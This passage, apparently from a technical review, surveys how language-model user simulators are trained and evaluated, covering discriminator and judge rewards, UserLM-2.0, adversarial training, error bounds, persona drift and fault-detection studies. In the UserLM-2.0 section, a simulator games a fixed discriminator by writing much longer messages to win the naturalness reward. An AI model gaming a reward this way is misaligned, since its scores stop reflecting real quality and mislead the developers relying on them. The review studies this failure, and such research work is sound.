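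It's also unclear that 57% is better than 50%, because a simulator that imitated people perfectly would win half the time on average. The 95% interval for the chat result runs from 52% to 62%, so people chose the simulator more often than they would by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge Wang and colleagues used for testing, also favored the simulator. It gave one version of the chat simulator an average score of 4.26, on a scale where 4 means undecided.

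We would expect this from a simulator whose replies are too typical. Someone who always picked the more typical reply, and guessed when the two were the same, would choose the always-A simulator over the real person 75% of the time. The simulator may simply avoid the clumsy or puzzling messages that real users sometimes send. Wang and colleagues generated only one reply per context for testing, so their results can't show whether the simulator's range of replies has narrowed.

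Sonnet rated the replies of the model trained with the Turing reward about as similar in content to the real replies as those of the model trained for similarity. Both rewards also helped in conversations unlike the training data. In dialogues about tasks such as booking a ride, the chat simulator's Turing score rose from 3.27 after SFT to 3.65 with the similarity reward and 3.86 with the Turing reward.

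#### The comparison with log-probability

Wang and colleagues conclude that their method beats log-probability in both human and automatic tests, but people never rated the model trained with the log-probability reward. The researchers left it out of the human study because it had scored worse than the other two models with the automatic judge.

That model was also a weak version of the latent-reasoning method, because Wang and colleagues left out the term that trains the model to produce the real reply, which they found made training more stable. GRPO still applies each thought's score to the reply the simulator wrote after it, but that score doesn't depend on what the reply says. So apart from any length penalty, the simulator gets no useful information about how to write replies and can improve only by choosing better thoughts.

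The SFT model is a better representative of likelihood training, and people did rate it, but it was trained on less data. For chat, SFT used 3,272 examples from 464 users, and the models trained with rewards were then trained on another 4,174 examples from 696 other users. No model received likelihood training on both sets, which would have been the natural control. Some of the improvement on Reddit, where both rewards did about equally well, could come from the extra data or from the penalty on replies of the wrong length.

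Wang and colleagues warn that a model trained to be indistinguishable from a particular person is well suited to impersonation, including fabricated messages and large-scale fraud. They recommend watermarks and better AI detectors, although a simulator trained to fool detectors may be harder to detect.

### UserLM-2.0

Gul and colleagues released UserLM-2.0 in October 2026, mainly to fix simulators that sound natural but wander off task. They took 2,000 user goals from held-out WildChat conversations and split each into one to seven subgoals. For example, someone who wants advice on losing weight might ask whether certain medicines cause weight gain, then what would happen if they gave up sugar. Each simulator had four conversations per goal with a small assistant model.

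UserLM-8b, which Naous and colleagues trained on likelihood alone, covered 64% of the subgoals on average, compared with 96% for the real users. Its coverage fell from 88% with one subgoal to 47% with seven. About 31% of its messages addressed none of the subgoals, compared with 7% of the real users' messages. The 14-billion-parameter likelihood-trained simulator from Suh and colleagues' study covered 61% on average. Both models might have scored higher with the filters that Naous and colleagues used to remove UserLM-8b's worst messages.

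#### How the reward works

The researchers first trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on the user's side of WildChat, keeping only conversations with more than one user message. They then used GRPO on complete simulated conversations, with this reward:

quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 1 if the simulator avoids three faults: copying its instructions, repeating itself word for word, and writing the assistant's part. Otherwise it is 0, which makes the whole reward 0. Coverage is the share of subgoals that the simulator conveyed, according to a judge. Naturalness is 1 if a discriminator rates the conversation as more likely real than simulated, and 0 otherwise. Termination is 0.2 for ending the conversation after covering every subgoal, −0.2 for ending it too early, and 0 for not ending it. A conversation that has none of the three faults, covers three of four subgoals, is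 rated as real and ends too early scores 0.75 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.55.

The simulator receives only a general description of the goal, while the coverage judge has the list of subgoals. This prevents the simulator from earning full coverage by rewording the list.

The discriminator is a small language model with 395 million parameters. It takes the general goal and the user's messages as input, but not the assistant's messages. When the researchers included those, the discriminator distinguished the conversations perfectly by the assistant's style, which revealed nothing about the simulated user.

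#### Why the discriminator has to change

The simulator reached the maximum naturalness reward within 75 steps when the discriminator was kept fixed. It did this by writing much longer messages over fewer turns, unlike real users. The discriminator had been trained to separate real conversations from the SFT model's, and its training data had no examples of this new behaviour. Its scores for such conversations were therefore partly accidental, and GRPO reinforced whatever scored well.

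Gul and colleagues therefore retrain the discriminator every 25 steps. Half of the conversations it trains on, both simulated and real, come from goals in the latest 25 steps and half from earlier in training, so it learns to detect the simulator's current behavior without forgetting how to detect its earlier behavior. When they tested each discriminator on conversations from other stages of training, earlier discriminators usually mistook a later simulator's conversations for real ones, while later discriminators usually recognized an earlier simulator's conversations as simulated.

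They also tried two prompted judges in place of the discriminator. One rated a conversation's naturalness from 1 to 5, and the other picked the real conversation out of a pair. In the table, a conversation counts as natural if at least one of three test discriminators scores it 0.5 or higher. A valid conversation must also pass the quality check, end on its own, and cover at least 80% of the subgoals.

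| Training after SFT | Natural | Valid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| Rewards without naturalness | 42.0% | 20.7% |
| With a fixed discriminator | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| With a judge that rates naturalness | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| With a judge that picks the real one | 24.5% | 7.0% |
| With a retrained discriminator (UserLM-2.0) | 71.8% | 46.2% |

Training with the fixed discriminator or either judge made the simulator less natural than training with no naturalness reward. The models trained with judges eventually wrote as many as 400 words per message.

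Gul and colleagues' conclusion that prompted judges are not effective for this purpose is too broad. Their judge was a 9-billion-parameter model that answered without reasoning, and with the prompt they chose, it picked the real conversation only 71% of the time. Turing-RL used a judge more than 40 times as large, with detailed instructions and a penalty for replies of the wrong length, and its simulator's replies did not reach 400 words. Comparing a retrained discriminator with a judge of that quality would be more informative.

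#### Better coverage, but not clearly more natural

| User | Coverage | Natural | Valid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| UserLM-8b | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| Suh and colleagues' 14B simulator | 60.7% | 40.9% | 14.1% |
| UserLM-2.0 after SFT only | 76.0% | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% |

UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations more than three times as often as the best earlier simulator. Likelihood training in the SFT stage alone reached 27.8%, which accounts for almost 14 of the 32 percentage points between the earlier simulator and the finished model. Gul and colleagues' newer and more carefully filtered data probably helped.

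The rewards clearly improved coverage. Only 4% of UserLM-2.0's messages addressed no subgoal, and it repeated information about as often as real users did. It was still wordier, with a median of 59 words per subgoal compared with 34 for real users.

The evidence on naturalness is mixed. Here are the average scores from the three test discriminators, where higher means more like a real user:

| Discriminator | After SFT | UserLM-2.0 | Real users |
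| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained for each simulator | 25.3 | 9.4 | 96.4 |
| Trained on all the simulators | 50.7 | 36.1 | 84.3 |
| Pangram | 50.7 | 59.2 | 85.1 |

Two of the three scores fell after reinforcement learning. The overall pass rate still rose slightly, because a conversation passes if it fools any one discriminator, and UserLM-2.0 did better against Pangram, the commercial AI-text detector.

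The discriminators trained for each simulator are the closest here to the best possible discriminator in the theory, and they recognized UserLM-2.0 more easily than its own SFT version. This is more striking because they use the same small language model as the training reward and much the same training procedure, which might be expected to favour UserLM-2.0. UserLM-2.0 had learned to fool a series of discriminators, but a new one could still detect a pattern. The pressure to cover every subgoal may have contributed, since real users have no such incentive.

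Gul and colleagues ran no human study of naturalness and didn't check whether assistants succeed as often with UserLM-2.0 as they do with people. They count a conversation as valid if it meets their criteria, which is weaker evidence than agreement with real outcomes.

### Predicting where a chatbot fails

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) compared their simulator with real outcomes in *DIAL*. They simulated users of Ash, a mental health support chatbot that their company develops. They first trained Llama-3.3-70B with supervised fine-tuning on up to 160,000 real sessions, then ran three rounds of adversarial training, each with a new discriminator.

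After every user message, the discriminator estimates the probability that the session is real. The message's reward is the resulting change in the log-odds. For example, a message that lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.3 has a reward of −1.25. The researchers find the two lowest-scoring messages in a session, have the simulator write eight alternatives to each, and train it to prefer the best alternative. The preferences stay fixed within a round, so the simulator can't keep searching for new weaknesses in the same discriminator.

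| Measure | After SFT | After three rounds | Real users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distinct two-word sequences in a session | 73% | 84% | 87% |
| People correctly identify the real session | 67% | 55% | – |

SFT made the simulated users repetitive, and more data didn't reliably help. The share of distinct two-word sequences rose from 76% to 78% as the training set grew from 10,000 to 40,000 sessions, then fell to 73% at 160,000. This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that likelihood training preserves variety, because the measure concerns repetition within a session, where the simulator has to continue from its own earlier messages. Likelihood training uses only recorded messages, so the simulator gets no practice at avoiding its own repetitions. A discriminator applied to simulated sessions can penalize those repetitions directly.

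The human judges were members of the research team who already knew the simulators' habits, which makes the 55% result more impressive. But each simulator had only 100 pairs of sessions, so chance could explain some of the drop from 67%.

Zhu and colleagues then measured how often 14 versions of the chatbot made mistakes with real and simulated users. The correlation between the two rates was 0.53 for the SFT simulator, 0.82 after the second adversarial round and 0.78 after the third. With only 14 versions, the 95% intervals are wide: roughly 0 to 0.83 for SFT and 0.51 to 0.94 for the second round. The results suggest that adversarial training made the simulator more useful, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

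### Why these methods start from likelihood

All three recent methods begin with SFT on real people's messages, and Li and colleagues had to continue likelihood training throughout. A practical reason is that GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group, and a naturalness reward of 0 or 1 produces no differences if every conversation in the group fails. UserLM-2.0 uses groups of eight, so if a simulator fooled the discriminator 1% of the time, only about 8% of its groups would contain a success. At 30%, about 94% would.

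Prompted assistants are close to the first case. On average, the discriminators trained for each simulator gave GPT-5.6-Sol's conversations a 0.3% probability of being real, compared with 25% for those of UserLM-2.0 after SFT. An indistinguishability reward reinforces replies a model already writes, so the model first needs to write some that could pass as human.

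## Whole conversations, individuals and populations

UserLM-8b, trained on likelihood alone, often leaves out much of what its user is supposed to want. One might blame an objective that scores a single turn at a time, but log-probability isn't short-sighted in itself. Write *u*ₜ for the person's turn number *t*, and *h*ₜ for everything both speakers said before it. Taking the assistant's replies as they come, the probability of the person's whole side of the conversation is the product of the probabilities of their turns, so

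log *p*(whole side) = Σ log *p*(*u*ₜ | *h*ₜ)

Raising the log-probability of each turn therefore raises the log-probability of everything the person said, including the order of their requests and when they gave up.

In training, the history *h*ₜ comes from a recorded conversation, but in use it contains the model's own earlier turns. If the model writes something odd in its second turn, it has to write its third in a conversation unlike those it was trained on. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

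### How errors add up

The KL divergence from real to simulated conversations is also the sum of the divergences at each turn, averaged over real conversation histories. The assistant's turns add nothing, as long as the same assistant talks to both the people and the simulator.

Suppose the average divergence is 0.02 nats per turn. Over 10 turns the total is 0.2 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the error in the probability of any event (the total variation distance) is at most

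√(0.2 / 2) ≈ 0.32

If 60% of real customers end up with a refund, between 28% and 92% of simulated customers will. This range already allows for the effect of the model's earlier mistakes on its later replies. The model can reach an unusual conversation history only by first writing a turn that people rarely write, and the divergence at that turn limits how often this can happen.

But this guarantee is weak. Keeping the bound to 0.05 over 10 turns requires an average divergence of at most 0.0005 nats per turn. At 0.02 nats per turn, the bound rises to 0.63 after 40 turns and reaches 1 after 100, where it no longer excludes any possible difference.

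In theory, longer sequences need not be harder to learn. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) explains that if some setting of the model's parameters matches the true distribution, and the model isn't too flexible, likelihood training has a guarantee that doesn't weaken with length, so the errors per turn would be smaller in longer conversations. If no setting matches, the guarantee gets worse as sequences get longer. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) suggests that the build-up of errors seen in practice comes from things like the architecture, the data and the optimization, rather than from a fundamental limit of next-token prediction. But no existing model is likely to match human conversation exactly, so the guarantee for simulators probably does get worse with length.

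The bound also stops applying if researchers change the assistant. Suppose the old assistant asked a clarifying question in 1% of the recorded histories, and the simulator handles those questions badly, with a divergence of 2 nats. They add only 0.02 nats to the average, so the problem would be hard to notice in the old test data. With a new assistant that asks a clarifying question every time, the divergence would be 2 nats at every turn. Lowering the temperature or truncating the probabilities also breaks the bound, because the simulator then samples from a different distribution. Nobody can check directly that the divergence is 0.02 nats, because the entropy of human replies is unknown.

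### Single turns and whole conversations

Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) compared the two situations in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*. They fine-tuned models of at most 1 billion parameters on 87,677 conversations between a telecoms company's customers and its support staff, then trained classifiers to tell simulated text from real text. The simulator wrote either a single customer turn after a real history, or a whole conversation in which it played both the customer and the support agent. The table gives the accuracy of the strongest type of classifier, where 50% is chance.

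| Simulator | Single turns | Whole conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3, 270M | 63.6% | 98.6% |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct, 0.5B | 77.9% | 97.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 80.0% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 92.9% | 100% |

A classifier has more text to go on in a whole conversation than in a single turn, so these figures are weaker evidence that errors build up than they appear. The real conversations average 20 turns, about 10 of them from the customer. If a classifier judged 10 customer turns separately, made independent mistakes and went with the majority, an accuracy of 77.9% per turn would become 97% per conversation, which would account for nearly all of Qwen's increase. For Gemma, the same calculation gives only 80%, so something else probably went wrong in its conversations.

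The simulated support agent may partly explain this result. When GPT-4o-mini played the agent opposite the Qwen customer, the classifier reached 100%. A cleaner test of whether errors build up would pair simulated customers with real support staff, or compare the fifth customer turn after a real history with the fifth turn after a simulated one.

### An average speaker, a person and a population

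Suppose half of all users are impatient in every message and the other half never are. A simulator that ignored the history would learn that 50% of messages are impatient. If it drew each of a user's five messages independently, only 1 in 32 of its conversations would be impatient throughout, compared with 1 in 2 in the data. Most of its users would be impatient in some messages and not in others, a pattern that never occurs in the data.

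Conditioning on the history fixes this, because after one impatient message the model can predict that the others will be impatient too. Training on log-probability favors using the history, since a simulator that ignores it has a loss of 0.69 nats on each turn, or 3.47 in total, while one that uses it has a loss of 0.69 on the first turn and zero after that. With a profile that mentions the user's impatience, the first turn becomes predictable too.

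Simulating an average speaker only requires a typical reply to each message. To simulate a particular person, the model needs a profile or enough of their earlier messages to pick up their habits. To simulate a population, it needs the right number of each kind of person. A simulator can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. For example, if Anna is patient and Ben isn't, a simulator that swaps their temperaments still represents the population correctly, but it misrepresents both individuals.

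#### How far simulated populations are from real ones

Mehri and colleagues compared 24 simulators using the goals from 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. They clustered behaviour such as how people make requests, how much background they give and how they respond to the assistant. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence (which can be at most 0.69) between the real and simulated shares of each cluster. For the top row, they matched each conversation with one in which a different person had a similar goal.

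| Users | Coding | Writing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| HumanLM | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.423 | 0.608 |

Every simulator was much further from real users than real users were from each other. UserLM-8b was the closest of the 24 to real users on writing, but several prompted assistants were closer on coding. Its training on WildChat may have helped it on both tasks, which makes the coding result more disappointing.

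The two trained simulators, UserLM-8b and HumanLM, were most clearly better in communication style and in what each message does, such as accepting or rejecting a suggestion. Gemini's simulated coders didn't reproduce the terse, businesslike orders that real users give, and they used thanks, greetings and goodbyes too often.

The method seems sound. Fifteen annotators saw three descriptions at a time, two from the same cluster and one from another, and picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time. The rankings also barely changed with other clustering methods. But the real users talked to ChatGPT, while the simulated ones talked to a Qwen model. People adapt to the assistant they are using, so part of the gap may come from the difference in assistants.

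*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) compares simulators outside WildChat, on airline and retail customer service. One of its measures, coverage, is based on how close each real session is to the nearest simulated one, and each simulated session to the nearest real one. UserLM-8b scored 0.62, against 0.01 for a prompted Llama-3.1-8B assistant and 0.64 for GPT-5.4 mini. At least by this measure, likelihood training on one population gave a small model some useful variety in a setting it hadn't trained on.

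#### Matching the mix of users

A prompted assistant can also produce a more realistic population if the prompt describes the kind of user to simulate. In Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic (2026), *Mine, Sample, Render*, a language model compares small groups of real conversations and lists how the users differ. It then labels 600 real coding conversations with these attributes. For each simulated user, the method samples a combination of attributes, based on how often they occur together in the data, and adds it to the prompt.

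On the same clustering measure, this lowered GPT-5.5's divergence from 0.517 to 0.309 and Kimi K2.6's from 0.609 to 0.298. Generic personas suited to coding slightly increased the divergence for four of the five models. These figures aren't directly comparable with the table above, because the simulators talked to a different assistant.

So these models could already imitate many kinds of real user, and mostly needed to be told how often to imitate each kind. GPT-5-mini improved much less, from 0.587 to 0.532, perhaps because it is worse at acting out the attributes. The approach is an alternative to likelihood training when a researcher has only a few hundred conversations. However, Triaridis and colleagues took both the attributes and the test conversations from WildChat, and didn't compare the approach with a likelihood-trained simulator.

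#### Learning to describe a person

Most projects have a language model write a person's profile without checking whether the profile helps. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) train the model that writes the profile in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*. Their model, UserRepGen-4B, reads a conversation and describes the user's task separately from their behaviour, so a researcher can pair the same behaviour with a new task.

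During training, a simulator acts out each description, and a judge compares the result with the real conversation and explains what the description missed. The model uses this feedback to rewrite the description, and likelihood training then teaches it to produce the improved version on the first try. Early descriptions used vague words like "goal-oriented", while later ones gave instructions a simulator could follow, such as adding constraints one at a time instead of stating them all at the start.

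Another judge, GPT-5.4 mini, rated from 1 to 10 how faithfully simulated users reproduced real users' behaviour in 700 conversations.

| Model that wrote the descriptions | Fidelity |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | 3.41 |
| Trained with GRPO on the judge's scores | 3.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.90 |
| UserRepGen-4B | 4.95 |

GRPO did poorly, possibly because a single number doesn't show what a description lacks and because the descriptions in a group often had nearly the same score. UserRepGen-4B also learned from a judge, but from the judge's written comments. Two of the seven datasets contain conversations with simulated users, so the scores partly measure how well one simulator can copy another.

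Describing a conversation that has already happened is easier than predicting how the same person will behave in the next one. For 147 people with at least two conversations, the researchers kept the task fixed and varied the description of the user's behaviour. Even a description of a random other person helped a lot compared with no description, because it made the simulator act less like an assistant. A description from the same person's other conversation helped only modestly more than a random person's, so most of the benefit came from making the simulator sound like a user in general.

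The descriptions do carry some information about who a person is. GPT-5.4 mini was given a description of one conversation and asked which of four other descriptions was of a conversation by the same person. It chose correctly 51% of the time with UserRepGen-4B's descriptions and 44% of the time with the full conversations instead, compared with 25% by chance. The difference between 51% and 44% is only 10 people out of 147, but any ability to link someone's conversations is a privacy risk.

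The trained descriptions fit individuals better, and this also brought the simulated population closer to real users. The Jensen–Shannon divergence fell from 0.315 to 0.273.

Kantharuban and Mueller represent each session as a vector instead of text. Their encoder learns from contrasts between what the real user wrote, what generic simulators would have written, and what other people wrote. A decoder turns the vector into instructions for any language model, and a separate sampler can generate vectors for new users. When the researchers gave simulators vectors from the wrong sessions, a judge's rating of the simulators' resemblance to the intended user fell from 0.38 to 0.21, so the vectors capture something about individual sessions.

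They also tested whether an agent succeeds and fails with simulated users as it does with real ones, which they call outcome calibration. Their simulators did better on this than other persona-based methods. But the methods that looked most human often didn't have the most accurate outcomes, so a developer who wants to estimate an agent's success rate has to test outcome calibration separately.

### What happens when the assistant changes

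Developers often want to use a simulator to predict how people would respond to an assistant that hasn't been released. Held-out log-probability can't measure how accurate those predictions are, because the people in the recorded conversations were responding to an older assistant. PRISM would allow a partial check, since its participants talked to 21 different models. Researchers could train a simulator on the conversations with some of those models and measure log-probability on the conversations with the others.

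#### Profiles that contain the outcome

A common way to control a simulator is to label complete conversations, for example as "frustrated user", and train the model to predict the user's turns given the label. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that such labels carry the behaviour of the assistant in those conversations into tests of a new assistant.

In their example, an assistant recommends one of two items. People buy the good item 80% of the time and the bad one 20% of the time. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of the recorded users bought something and have the label "buyer". A new assistant always recommends the good item, which should raise the share of users who buy from 50% to 80%. But if half of the simulated users start out with the label "buyer", half will buy regardless of what the assistant recommends, and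 the simulation will show no improvement.

This happens even if the model predicts every turn perfectly given the label, and longer conversations make it worse. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that when the new assistant differs from the old one, the variance of the correction needed to recover the right answer can grow geometrically with the number of turns.

UserLM-8b's goals may have a milder form of the problem, because GPT-4o wrote them after reading the whole conversation. If someone asked for a packing list only because the assistant had suggested one, the goal might mention the list, and the simulated user would then ask for it even if the assistant hadn't suggested it. The vectors in Kantharuban and Mueller's replays also come from completed conversations. Their training discourages the encoder from storing the task and the outcome but can't guarantee that it won't.

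The simplest remedy is to describe only what was true before the conversation began, such as the user's impatience. Another is to have the simulator update the user's mood at each turn, using only what has happened so far. A third is to give the simulator a description of how the assistant behaves. In experiments on two dialogue datasets, these changes removed the bias and worked with assistants that were new to the simulator. However, they give developers somewhat less control. A developer can ask for an impatient user but can't require the user to end up angry, because a good assistant might prevent it.

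#### Simulated people who change with the treatment

Even a profile that contains no outcome leaves most of a person unspecified, and the model may fill in the missing details differently depending on the assistant. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two health coaches and a simulated user described only as a 30-year-old man. The model may simulate a serious athlete if the coach discusses exercise in technical terms, and a less active man if the coach keeps to generalities. The two coaches are then in effect tested on different men, although the developer thinks the man is the same.

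This can distort a result. Suppose half of 30-year-old men are athletes, and that athletes rate any coach 8 out of 10, while everyone else rates any coach 5. The coach makes no difference, so both coaches should average 6.5. But if the model plays an athlete 80% of the time with the technical coach and 30% of the time with the other, the ratings will average 7.4 and 5.9, and the technical coach will appear to be 1.5 points better.

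With *x* for the kind of person, *L* for the profile and *a* for the coach, a randomized experiment measures

Σ P(*x* | *L*) × (average rating by *x* of coach *a*)

while the simulation measures

Σ P(*x* | *L*, *a*) × (average rating by *x* of coach *a*)

In a real experiment, random assignment gives both coaches the same mix of people. A language model has learned from text in which people chose their own coaches, so the coach is evidence about the person. Better likelihood training doesn't remove this effect, because if athletes do choose technical coaches more often, the model with the lowest possible loss should infer that someone talking to a technical coach is more likely to be an athlete.

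The problem should be smaller for a simulator trained only on logs from a single assistant. If that assistant saw only the user's messages, its replies contain no information about the user beyond what was in those messages, so the model shouldn't learn to treat them as further evidence about the user. This doesn't hold if users chose among several assistants, or if the assistant remembered earlier chats that the log leaves out. It also doesn't hold for conversations between friends, who know things about each other that they don't say.

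To detect the drift, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated users about things the treatment can't change, such as their race or citizenship. If the answers differ between the two conditions, the simulated people differ too. In one experiment, the users answered a political survey question after a leading statement. In two others, they discussed a book or film with an assistant instructed to be positive or negative about it. Most of the models drifted substantially. In the film experiment, two of the smallest and oldest models hardly drifted, perhaps because they are worse at inferring what kind of person they should simulate.

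Even without any drift, the two conditions will differ somewhat by chance. If each has 30 simulated conversations and half of the users have a given yes-or-no trait, the shares of users with that trait will differ by about 10 percentage points on average. For Gemini 3 Flash, which had only 5 conversations per condition for each persona, the average difference would be about 25 points.

The researchers reduced the drift by adding detail to the profile. In each round, they asked simulated users in both conditions about a further trait, picked one of the answers at random, and added it to the profile for the next round. Adding region, income, education or marital status sometimes made the drift worse. Questions closely related to the experiment usually helped, and the measured effect stabilized after a few rounds. The method didn't work for every model, and a stable estimate can still be wrong.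 The experiments used general-purpose models with prompted personas, so they don't show how much a simulator like UserLM-8b would drift.

### What current evaluations can detect

Two studies from November 2026 examined the evaluations themselves. In one, Veyret and colleagues had 16 volunteers compare pairs of support conversations. Over 333 votes, the volunteers rated the fine-tuned Qwen model's conversations almost as realistic as real ones (1103 against 1111 on the Elo scale used for chess players) and GPT-4o-mini's the least realistic, at 845. Yet the classifier easily distinguished Qwen's conversations from real ones. It may have relied on quirks that don't matter, or on the wrong mix of features across the whole group of conversations, which nobody can see by reading two at a time.

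A prompted judge was less reliable than either. GPT-4o-mini rated its own simulated customers 4.98 out of 5 for coherence and real customers 4.52. Real customers are sometimes incoherent, so raising a simulator's coherence score can easily make it less realistic.

In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether each evaluation method scored a simulator lower after they deliberately made it faulty. They changed the simulator's instructions or profile in ten ways, for example to make the simulated user approve broken work, pursue a different goal, stop early or favour one agent.

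Three existing sets of measures detected five or six of the ten faults. A fourth, adapted from the study that supplied the customer-service tasks for testing OdysSim, detected none. None of the four detected that the simulated user favoured one agent, although this changed how the agents ranked. When every user in a group approved broken work, the best measure in one set almost always scored that group higher than the unaltered group, perhaps because users who are satisfied with everything can look very consistent.

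Zhou and colleagues built their own set of measures, which detected all ten faults. That isn't surprising, because they designed it with these gaps in mind and counted a fault as detected if any one measure fell. The measures were much less useful for screening individual conversations. At a threshold that let through 5% of faulty conversations, the best measure kept only 10% of sound ones. The set's comparison of populations missed early stopping, because the original simulator talked for longer than real users and cutting it short made it look more realistic.

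Log-probability could serve as another check on simulators whose token probabilities are available. Telling a simulator to approve broken work should lower the probability it assigns to real users' complaints, and telling it to stop early should lower the probability of the later messages those users wrote. Zhou and colleagues didn't try this.

They did use their measures to compare six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people built things like websites and games with an AI agent. Each simulator received three scores out of 100. The first compares the simulator's ranking of nine agents with the ranking from real users' reactions, the second compares behaviour across the whole population, and the third measures whether each simulated user kept the real person's goal, requirements and manner. The table shows three of the six simulators.

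| Simulator | Ranking of agents | Population | Individuals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with a detailed profile | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| SimulatorArena's method, with GPT-5-mini | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 |

SimulatorArena's method ranked the agents best, but Sonnet 5 was the simulator most like real users. The difference in ranking is small. Of the 36 pairs of agents, SimulatorArena's method put 30 in the same order as real users did, and Sonnet 5 put 26.

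MIMESIS-9B, the only one of the six trained specifically to simulate users, came close to real users as a population but did worst on individuals and on ranking agents. It received only a goal and the agent's messages, while the simulators with detailed profiles could also inspect the files that the agent had produced. MIMESIS-9B therefore had little basis for complaining about the website, because it couldn't see whether it worked.
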